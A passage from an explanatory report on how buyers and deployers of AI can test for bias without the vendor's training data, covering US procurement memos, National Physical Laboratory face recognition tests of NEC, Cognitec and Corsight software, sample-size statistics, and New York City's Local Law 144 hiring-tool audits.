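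For more sensitive uses, such as chatbots for the public, an agency may also ask for the vendor's bias tests and their methods, the instructions and filters that shape the answers, and any changes a reseller has made.

The memorandum implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", so its "bias" means ideological slant. A vendor could satisfy it with a test that compares answers to matched political questions. An agency would not learn from that test whether the model summarises women's job applications less favourably than men's.

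Agencies should, where practicable, avoid forcing vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". The list of documents also omits the training data, although a data card may summarise that data.

Hickok (2026), of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and does not repeat M-25-22's requirement for independent evaluation. She notes that it sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the big developers already had contracts.

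That last criticism is only partly right, since Vought wrote M-26-04 to complement M-25-22, not to replace it, and M-25-22 still applies to language models. But M-25-22 also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor when they think that "most appropriate". An agency could use that exception and rely on M-26-04's documents, leaving it with only the vendor's evidence.

The administration's case for lighter demands is partly about speed. The White House (2025) announcement of M-25-22 quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blaming slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vought gives a more practical reason in M-26-04, that agencies often buy through resellers, who know only what the developer is willing to tell them. A demand that resellers cannot meet would reduce the number of bidders without producing any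 information.

The lighter approach to model weights is reasonable. Few agencies have staff who could find a bias by studying billions of numbers, and a leak would hurt the vendor badly. An agency that gives up access to the weights should insist more firmly on running its own tests. M-26-04 will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How AI gets past the buyers

All these terms depend on someone negotiating a contract. Nari Johnson, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities and found that cities acquire much of their AI in other ways. Departments buy cheap tools without competitive bidding, accept free trials, or find that a vendor has added AI to software the city already uses. Even in a formal purchase, a single city may have little power to change a large vendor's standard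 terms.

Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals across agencies and jurisdictions. They all agreed that buyers should evaluate AI differently from ordinary software, that the evaluations should be independent, and that vendors should disclose risks before the sale. The interviews are evidence of what buyers want, but not much evidence of how often they get it. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reviewed the guidance available to local authorities in 2024 and found no clear and complete account of how to buy AI in the public interest, so council officers would have had trouble finding out what to ask for.

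Price is a poor guide to which purchases deserve review. According to Hickok, xAI agreed to supply Grok to the federal government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. A city that reviews only purchases above a certain value would miss such offers. A free trial is also the cheapest time to test a product, if the vendor's trial terms allow testing and someone measures the results.

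AI features added to existing software are harder to catch. M-25-22 exempts AI embedded in a "common commercial product" that has substantial other uses, such as a word processor that suggests text. The GSA clause is stricter because it covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. The Australian government's model clauses also cover suppliers who merely use AI to deliver a service. A deployer can handle most of these cases with one sentence in every software contract that requires the supplier to ask before switching on any AI feature.

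Even the US government had to bargain over its AI contract terms. In its first draft, in March 2026, GSA claimed a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It narrowed the licence in June after industry objections, and after more than 75 further comments it softened other duties to "reasonable" or "best" efforts. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters welcomed the result but still worry about how it will work. A small council will do worse on its own, but it can buy jointly with other councils or start from clauses that a government has already negotiated.

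### A council whose supplier refuses

Suppose an English council wants software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error, so that officers can investigate the highest scores. The supplier refuses any access to its training data. The council can ask for the following instead, starting with what would reveal most about the effect on its residents:

| | Substitute | What it would reveal | What would stay hidden |
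|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trial on new claims, in which officers do not see the scores and check a random sample | How often the tool wrongly flags honest claimants and misses real errors, for each group | The cause of any disparity |
| 2 | Scores for the council's own past claims | Which groups get higher scores, quickly and before purchase | Errors in claims that nobody investigated |
| 3 | An independent test of the same version, with counts for each group | Error rates elsewhere | Whether they hold for this council |
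| 4 | The tool's inputs, and the outcome it learned to predict | Likely sources of bias, such as postcodes that stand in for ethnicity | How much difference they make |
| 5 | Statistics on the training data | Groups or places with few examples | Whether the figures are true |
| 6 | Complaints and error reports from other customers | Problems that came up in use | Problems that nobody looked for |
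| 7 | A signed promise that the tool does not discriminate | Almost nothing, though the council could sue if it proved false | Nearly everything |

The first option is better than the second because it includes a random sample. Past records contain a known outcome only for claims that officers chose to investigate. If they investigated one neighbourhood more than others, they will have found more fraud there, and a tool that gives that neighbourhood high scores will look accurate. The random sample includes claims that neither the officers nor the tool suspected. Checking the sample is expensive, because most of those claims will turn out to be correct.

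The second option has another problem. If the supplier trained the tool on this council's old claims and their outcomes, the tool will do better on them than on new ones. The council should get the supplier to state in writing whether the training data includes the council's records. The supplier can do this without sharing the data.

In the negotiation, the council can offer to keep the answers to the fourth and fifth requests confidential, since these are closest to the supplier's trade secrets, and it can drop the fifth if it has to. It should keep at least one of the first two, because without either it would know nothing about how the tool treats the council's residents. The council should record each request the supplier refuses and the reason given, because under *Bridges* it may have to show a court what enquiries it made.

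## Testing a face recognition system from its outputs

A buyer with the right to test a face recognition system still has to design a test that can detect bias. It can do this without the training data if it has people whose ethnicity, sex and age it knows, a watchlist whose contents it controls, and enough walks past a camera to distinguish real differences between groups from chance. The National Physical Laboratory has applied one such method to software from NEC, Cognitec and Corsight, which supply British police forces.

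### The recruits and their walks

The laboratory collected its test material in July and August 2022 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, as Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes. It recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. They stated their own ethnicity and gender:

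| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed or other | 8 | 16 |

The recruits joined the crowds at five ordinary police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Each was supposed to walk past the cameras ten times, and staff logged each walk by scanning a barcode on the recruit's badge. All 401 took part, with 45 to 136 present each day, and made 3,988 logged walks. The organisers asked them to walk normally, in pairs if they liked, and not to look down at a phone. It was sunny on all five days, and several recruits wore sunhats or sunglasses, as many passers-by did.

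The recruits' pictures were not on the watchlists officers were using, so their walks did not interrupt police work. The police saved the video, and the laboratory can replay it through any product it wants to test.

### Two runs of the same video

To build the watchlist, the laboratory takes a custody-style photograph of each recruit on the day of the walks. It adds about 180,000 "filler" pictures of other people from the Metropolitan Police's custody records, about 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes.

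The National Physical Laboratory then runs the video twice, so each walk counts towards both the TPIR and the FPIR. In the first run, the watchlist contains the recruits and the fillers. Every recruit counts as a wanted person, so the laboratory can measure the TPIR. In the second run, it takes the recruits' pictures off the list, so any match is wrong and the laboratory can measure the FPIR.

The watchlist is deliberately much longer than a real one. Essex Police uses about 2,000 pictures, and with a list that short, good software might produce no false alerts in 4,000 walks, leaving the laboratory with none to compare between groups.

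To compare groups, the laboratory first calculates a TPIR for each recruit. Someone the software recognised on nine walks out of ten has a TPIR of 90%. The laboratory then averages these rates within each group, such as Black men, and calculates a standard error, which measures how far the average might be from the group's true average because of who happened to be recruited.

The laboratory uses Welch's t-test to compare two groups, which measures the difference between their averages relative to the standard errors. For three or more groups, it uses analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within each group. Both tests produce a p-value, the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The laboratory calls a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. It makes many comparisons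 without adjusting for their number, and warns that some false alarms are therefore likely.

### Results for NEC and Cognitec

The first product tested was a newer version of NEC's NeoFace, the software from the *Bridges* case. At its default threshold of 0.6, it correctly identified recruits on 89% of their walks. With a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield expected it to wrongly flag about one in 6,000 innocent passers-by. Older versions had reached only about 72%, and had wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 even with shorter watchlists.

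A threshold of 0.64, which the Metropolitan Police adopted in 2024, produced no false matches. At 0.6, seven recruits had at least one false match, too few to show a pattern. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black recruits than white or Asian recruits had false matches, so Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher.

The clearest gap in NEC's correct matches was by age. The software identified 83% of the under-20s and 90% of everyone else. But all the under-18s came on the busiest day, when taller people sometimes hid them from the cameras. Mansfield attributed the gap to a mixture of age, height and crowding. A test like this can show a gap between groups simply because they came on different days.

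Because the police use Cognitec's software on still pictures, the National Physical Laboratory tested it with photographs of the recruits instead of the video. Some were custody-style, some came from a phone like those that officers carry, some from an ordinary camera, and some were selfies. There were 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513. Thresholds decide how often it offers somebody when the right person is not there:

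| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search with a picture of a Black person was more than 100 times as likely to return a wrong match as one with a picture of a white person. Among Black people, the rate of wrong matches was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. These differences were far too large to be due to chance.

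Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found 98% of Asian recruits, 91% of white recruits and 87% of Black recruits, differences that were also significant. A threshold of 0.85 looks best on these figures. At that setting the software found Black and white recruits equally often, at about 97%, and made fewer than a tenth as many false matches as at 0.8.

A police force could not simply adopt the 0.85 threshold, because the recruits' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. A blurred still from a shop camera tends to get different scores, so the laboratory says a force may have to tune the threshold to its own pictures. The person at risk is also different, because a wrong match in this kind of search may send the police to the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, while the suspect in the still loses nothing.

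### Results for Corsight

For Corsight's Apollo 4, the product that Essex Police uses, the laboratory went back to the video. The percentages in the last two columns apply to the full list of 180,000:

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | TPIR, Black men | TPIR, white men | False alerts (people affected) | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 97% | 92% | 48 (27) | 5.02% | 0.12% |
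| 50 | 92% | 96% | 89% | 21 (10) | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 94% | 86% | 7 (3) | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 92% | 83% | 2 (1) | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 87% | 80% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The force's setting of 55 gives a TPIR of 89%, the same as NEC's software at 0.6.

The number of people affected matters more than the number of alerts. At 55, only one Black woman had a false alert. The average rate across the 60 Black women was 0.83%, so she must have had five of the seven false alerts, in ten walks. She presumably looks like somebody in the filler pictures. Without her, the rate for Black women would have been zero. At 50, the averages imply that Black women had 16 of the 21 false alerts, spread over more people, and the differences between groups became significant.

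The table also shows that two kinds of fairness conflict. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrows the gap in correct matches between wanted Black and white men from eight points to five, but it produces six times as many false alerts for Black women.

### What the laboratory means by "equitable"

The laboratory considers software equitable if the test finds no statistically significant difference in error rates between groups, or finds a difference that is inconsequential for the people affected. It does not require identical error rates, because no test of real people would produce them. To judge the consequences of false alerts from live cameras, it uses a benchmark from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which suggests that the FPIR should be below one in 1,000 in most deployments.

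On these criteria, Corsight's software was equitable at a threshold of 55, because the differences were not significant. At 50, the difference in false alerts was significant, so the verdict depended on the benchmark of one in 1,000. With a watchlist of 18,000, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 0.27%, well above the benchmark, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about 0.027%, below the benchmark, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at the same threshold.

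A system passes the first way if the laboratory finds no significant difference between groups, which is more likely with fewer people because the standard errors are larger. The laboratory gives this loss of statistical power as its reason for not recruiting fewer than 401 people. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a report that calls a system "equitable" after a test on 40 people.

The second way allows large relative differences. At a threshold of 45 and with a list of 1,800, the laboratory's figures imply false alerts for about one Black woman in 2,000 and one white man in 43,000. The laboratory counts this as equitable because both rates are below the benchmark. The risk to any one passer-by is tiny, but it adds up when a force scans millions of faces. If Black women made up 2% of a crowd of 2.6 million, roughly the number Essex had scanned by February 2026, they would have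 about 26 false alerts. If white men made up 40% of the same crowd, they would have about as many, despite being 20 times as numerous.

### From a long watchlist to a short one

The laboratory calculated the result for a list of 1,800 rather than running the video against one. It assumed that false alerts fall in proportion to the size of the list, provided that the rate is low, and that the TPIR hardly changes. On this assumption, the FPIR of 0.17% measured at threshold 55 becomes 0.017%, or one in 5,700, with 18,000 pictures and one in 57,000 with 1,800.

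People who quote the results often confuse figures from different lists. Essex Police states on its website that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", which it equates to fewer than one per 57,000 faces. But 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure fits the list of 180,000, and the one-in-57,000 figure fits the list of 1,800.

The same confusion may have affected the choice of threshold. According to Essex Police, the police's chief scientific adviser thought that lowering it to 51 was not necessarily worth it, because correct identifications would rise by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. The laboratory's measurements suggest an increase in false alarms of about 0.23 percentage points for the list of 180,000. With the 2,000 pictures that Essex uses, the increase would be about 0.0026 points, or one more false alarm for every 39,000 innocent passers-by. The adviser's conclusion may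 still be right, but the increase in false alarms is about 90 times smaller than the quoted figure.

Proportional scaling assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, which is not true of some vendors' products. If Corsight's false alerts did not depend on the length of the list, Essex would have had about 4,500 in its 2.6 million faces. With proportional scaling it would have had about 50, and it recorded four. So the false alerts do fall steeply as the list gets shorter, and the laboratory's estimate was, if anything, too high. This is probably due in part to the woman with five false alerts, without whom the prediction would be about 14.

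Another reason is the make-up of the list, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity. A balanced list of 1,800 contains 300 Black women, but Black women were about 1% of the people arrested in the figures that the National Physical Laboratory used in its Cognitec report. A list that mirrored those arrests would contain about 18 Black women and 1,250 white men. An innocent Black woman would then have far fewer lookalikes on the list than in the test, and an innocent white man about four times as many. A balanced list is right for comparing how well the algorithm handles different groups. To predict who will be stopped in Southend, a force would have to repeat the calculation with its own list.

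### The Cambridge trial

The University of Cambridge researchers found the ten-point gap between Black and white people on the watchlist during a live deployment in Chelmsford, where 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans. According to Biometric Update, the system identified only about half of the people on the watchlist at the threshold of 55, compared with 89% in the laboratory test. It also identified men more often than women. The difference between Black participants and others was statistically significant.

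False alerts were very rare, but four of the six were for Black people, who made up 536 of the trial's 2,251 observations. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be chance alone, but called it "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If all groups had the same error rate, four or more out of six would happen about 3% of the time. This assumes the six alerts were for six different people, and the laboratory's results show that one person can easily account for several. Jennings nevertheless summarises the finding as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification", but six alerts are too few to support that claim.

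Both studies found that the software recognised Black people, and Black men in particular, more often than white people. They seem to contradict each other because they differ on how large the gap is and whether it could be due to chance. News reports such as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* contrast the statistically significant disparity in one study with the insignificant one in the other.

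The difference in the size of the gap between groups may come largely from the test conditions. The laboratory's recruits walked on bright summer days, and the software compared them with good photographs taken hours earlier. The Cambridge actors walked in February, and the system missed half of them. A gap between groups is widest when the system identifies about half of the people, and it shrinks as the system gets closer to identifying everybody.

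Suppose each group's scores form a bell curve, and the curve for Black participants is centered a quarter of a standard deviation above the curve for white participants. If the threshold falls near the middle of the curves, the gap in correct matches is about ten points, as in Cambridge. If it is low enough that 88% of white participants pass, the gap is about four points. The laboratory measured a three-point gap, with 91% for Black recruits and 88% for white recruits. The same underlying bias could have produced both results.

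If that is right, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to a poorly lit street, and the laboratory's test understates the disparity Essex should expect in bad conditions. The laboratory could easily check this explanation by making its conditions harder, for example by replacing the same-day photographs with old ones, and seeing whether the gap widens.

Whether the gap could be chance depends partly on how the analysts count repeated walks by the same actor. There were about 12 observations per actor in Cambridge, and probably about 45 Black actors. A ten-point gap is far too large to be chance if every observation counts as an independent trial, but it could easily be chance if each actor counts only once. The right count is somewhere in between, because someone the software misses on one walk is more likely to be missed on the next.

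Essex's independent data ethics committee sensibly told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two teams together to explain why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

### Whether unequal correct matches are a harm

A software error that leads police to stop an innocent person clearly wrongs that person. It is less clear who is wronged when a system correctly identifies a larger share of wanted Black people than of wanted white people. Essex Police emphasises that neither study found the software excessively flagging the wrong people, which it calls the "central national concern". The laboratory also treats false alerts as generally more serious for the person concerned than missed identifications. On this view, a wanted Black person who is correctly identified has no grounds for complaint, because the police were entitled to look for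 them, and a wanted white person who is missed has even less reason to complain.

Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Liberty Investigates that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified as on the watchlist if he is Black. "To me, that warrants further investigation," he said. This concern applies even if no innocent person is stopped. If two men on the watchlist have committed the same offence, the software makes one more likely to be arrested because of his race. Most people would object if a police chief ordered officers to look a little less hard for white suspects, even if every Black suspect they arrested was guilty.

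The campaign group Liberty, which supported Bridges, blurred the issue when it responded to the pause in Essex by warning that members of the public would "continue to be wrongly identified" (Liberty, 2026). The study's main finding was about people whom the system had identified correctly, and only the six false alerts offer any support for Liberty's warning.

Bland's objection seems right in principle, and there are two more reasons to take the disparity seriously. Essex had about 350 correct alerts and four false ones by February 2026, so an imbalance among the correct alerts affects many more people. Watchlists also include missing people and people at risk of harm, who benefit from an alert. Groups that the software recognises less often, which included women in the Cambridge trial, miss out on that benefit more often.

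The force's best reply is that a threshold below 55, which the Cambridge researchers suggested, would narrow the gap among wanted people but cause more false alerts for innocent Black women. How much this matters depends on the size of the list. With 2,000 pictures, the laboratory's figures imply that lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 would raise a Black woman's chance of a false alert from about one in 11,000 to one in 3,400. Both rates are within the College of Policing's benchmark. Someone who thinks any wrongful stop outweighs an uneven chance of arrest should stay at 55, but 50 is a reasonable choice for someone who gives much weight to treating suspects equally.

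### How many people a test needs

The National Physical Laboratory found a TPIR of 94% for 51 Black men and 86% for 86 white men, and reported that the variation was not significant. A reader could easily take this to mean that the gap is not real. How much the figures can rule out depends on what counts as one trial. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the gap, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times out of 100:

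| What counts as one trial | Sample | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Each man, once | 51 and 86 men | −2 to +18 |
| Each man's average over his ten walks | 51 and 86 men | +3 to +13 |
| Each walk | about 510 and 860 walks | +5 to +11 |

The first row is the simplest calculation, and its interval includes zero, so there may be no gap. But it ignores the fact that ten walks measure a man's recognition rate better than one. The last row overstates the information in the data by treating ten walks by one man as ten different men. The middle row uses the laboratory's own averages and standard errors, and its interval excludes zero.

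A direct comparison of Black men with white men would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.002. The laboratory's p-value of 0.15 comes from a broader test for any differences among all six combinations of sex and ethnicity. The other four groups lie between 88% and 92%, which makes the gap between Black and white men harder to detect in that test. But the direct comparison can mislead, because six groups form 15 pairs, and anyone who picks out the highest and lowest after seeing the results will find a gap that looks significant by chance more than 5% of the time. The gap is probably real, since the Cambridge trial found one in the same direction, but this test alone does not prove it.

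Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on the test as well as the software. At a threshold of 55, the true positive identification rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for Black recruits than for white recruits, and the differences by ethnicity were not significant. At a threshold of 40, the gap was the same but the differences were significant. Individual recruits' rates varied less at the lower threshold, so the test could estimate the averages more precisely.

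A buyer can work out the necessary size before recruiting anyone. It chooses the smallest gap that it would care about and the statistical power it wants, which is the chance that the test will detect the gap if it exists. The usual choice is 80%. If the true rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each person counts once, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

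The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the values from the bell curve for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 94% and 86% the formula gives 217 people per group. With 51 and 86 people the power would be only about 36%, so the test would miss a gap of that size nearly two times out of three. Other gaps need very different numbers:

| True rates in the two groups | People needed in each |
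|---|---|
| TPIR of 95% and 85% | 137 |
| TPIR of 94% and 86% | 217 |
| TPIR of 92% and 88% | 878 |
| FPIR of 0.3% and 0.1% | about 7,800 |

Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Repeated walks greatly reduce that number, which is the main reason for having each person walk ten times. If recruits vary as much as the laboratory's did and each walks ten times, about 62 people in each group would be enough to detect the gap between 94% and 86%.

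Tests for false alerts usually produce none, and a different rule then applies. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent people pass without a false alert is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest plausible *p*, which is about 3/*n* when the rate is small. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 people with no false alerts to show a rate below one in 1,000, and needs that many in every group for which it wants to make the claim.

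Testing 300 people on ten walks each is a poor substitute for testing 3,000 people, because someone who resembles a person on the list will resemble that person on every walk, as the woman with five false alerts did.

No police force is likely to recruit 3,000 volunteers from each ethnic group, so the laboratory used a long watchlist instead. At a threshold of 63, none of the 60 Black women had a false alert, which by itself shows only that their rate was below about 5% with a watchlist of 180,000 pictures. If false alerts fall in proportion to the list's length, that limit becomes about 0.056%, or one in 1,800, for a list of 2,000, which meets the benchmark. The conclusion depends entirely on this software scaling that way. A tester can check this with little effort at a low threshold, where false alerts are common, by cutting the filler list in half and seeing whether false alerts halve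 too.

Records of street deployments can cover large numbers of faces, but they lack ethnic groups. Essex Police lists 16 deployments on its website in which the cameras captured 281,344 faces and the system produced no incorrect alerts, although one entry records an incorrect intervention. By the 3/*n* rule, the incorrect alert rate for the whole crowd is below about one in 94,000. If 5% of those faces belonged to Black people, the upper limit for them would be about one in 4,700. That 5% is invented, and the same person may have walked past more than once, so a force that wanted to rely on such a figure would have to sample its own crowds.

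### What the result covers

A test like the laboratory's measures how one version of the software performs at known settings, under the test conditions, for the groups that took part. A deployer can use the results to choose a threshold or reject a product without access to the vendor's training data. The test does not show why a disparity exists, and it provides little evidence about groups with few participants. The laboratory has no separate results for the 24 participants of mixed or other ethnicity. Its Asian group of 98 combines people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other backgrounds, with too few of each to analyse separately. The findings on Apollo 4 may also be out of date, because Corsight has since adjusted its algorithm.

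Secret training data can still undermine the test if it includes the test faces. The laboratory has used the same faces since 2022 so that its results for different products are comparable. Software trained on those faces would do better in the test than on the street, and further output testing with the same faces would not reveal this. The organisers therefore have to keep the test faces away from vendors, and should add new recruits from time to time. A product that does much worse with the new faces than with the old ones was probably trained on the old ones.

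## Testing tools that score or rank people

Testers can mark every result of a face recognition trial right or wrong because they know who is on the watchlist. They cannot do this with a tool that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or predicts illness, because nobody yet knows who would do the job well, repay the loan or fall ill. An employer, lender or hospital that sees only the scores and its own records can compare how often each group passes, submit the same case twice with only the name changed, or compare the scores with later outcomes.

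### Comparing pass rates

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 120 men and 66 women. The pass rates are 30% and 22%. The impact ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate, here 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages the group.

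The ratio measures the size of a gap. To find out whether chance could explain it, the employer calculates

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the pass rate for everybody together, here 186 out of 700. The result is about 2.4. If the tool passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time. American courts often look for a z of two or more.

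The two measures can disagree. The rules under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which makes employers audit their hiring tools for bias, include a sample audit with these figures (z is added here):

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio | z against white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 | |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 2.5 |
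| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.9 |

Native American women are the only group in the sample with a selection ratio below four fifths, but there are only 17 of them, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Black men are above the four-fifths threshold, but their lower selection rate is unlikely to be due to chance. An employer that checked only the four-fifths rule would investigate the gap for Native American women and miss the better-supported one for Black men.

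### What pass rates leave out

An impact ratio does not account for qualifications. In the first example, suppose the employer requires a licence that 240 of the men and 132 of the women hold, and the tool passes only licence holders. It then passes half of the licensed applicants of each sex. The ratio is still 0.73, but the cause is the licence requirement, and the employer has to ask whether the job needs one. A ratio of 1.0 can also hide a bias against women if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

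The ratio also includes only the people who reached the tool. If an online form had already rejected 100 women and 20 men for employment gaps, the pass rates for everyone who tried to apply would be 16.5% and 28.6%, and the ratio would be 0.58. The city's law does not cover software that scans a bank of résumés to choose whom to invite to apply, so an audit there would miss anyone the software passed over.

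For tools that return a score instead of a pass or fail, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But few employers interview half of their applicants, and the gap between groups can be wider at a stricter cut-off. If two groups of equal size have scores that form bell curves with centres a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the lower share divided by the higher is 0.85 at the median, but 0.66 if the employer interviews only the top 5%. An employer with the scores can work out this ratio at the cut-off it uses and at others nearby, and may find one that suits the job equally well with a smaller gap. It must apply that cut-off to everybody, because Title VII forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex.

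### The federal retreat from the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government is abandoning. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC planned to issue its repeal in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review.

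Employers still have good reason to calculate the ratio. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree describes this kind of analysis as a statistical way to measure whether outcomes differ between groups, separate from any legal theory. The repeal would remove the official pass mark of 0.8, which was not a very good threshold.

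### New York's compulsory audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

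At a minimum, the audit must contain:

- the selection rate or scoring rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two
- the impact ratio for each of these groups
- the number of people whom the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the city's sample, the 17 Native American women fall below that limit.

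An auditor can do all this without seeing the training data or the model. But the audit does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds for the claims in the Workday case, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. For tools that select candidates, the selection rate may also reflect who moved forward after recruiters saw the tool's recommendation, in which case recruiters who correct a biased tool's recommendations will make it look fair.

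Employers may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which is how a vendor can commission one audit for all its customers. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on such an audit outright. An employer that has used it must contribute its own records. The City of New York does not require the pooled employers to have used the tool for the same kind of job, and this can hide a disparity completely. In this invented case, a vendor pools two employers:

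| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 pass (80%) | 180 of 300 pass (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst jobs | 60 of 300 pass (20%) | 10 of 100 pass (10%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 140 of 400 pass (35%) | 190 of 400 pass (47.5%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men at both employers and come out ahead in the pooled figures only because most of them applied for the jobs that were easier to get. Any employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit should ask for its own figures, broken down by type of job.

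If an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that do not come from real use of the tool. The city has not defined "statistically significant" and sets no standard for the test data.

The law does not require an employer to act on the results. In another of the city's sample audits, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and the published figure would be useful to anyone who sued.

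### Whether employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for the low numbers. An outsider cannot tell a company that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

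Existing audits are hard to use. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all, and reported extensive difficulty finding and archiving them and extracting the numbers. These audits probably also make the tools look better than they are overall, since an employer with a bad result can drop the tool or decide that the law does not apply to it.

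In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The staff also made test complaints to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

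The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more thoroughly and involve the city's technology office. It declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found. Without looking for violations itself, the department has little basis for its view that non-compliance is not widespread.

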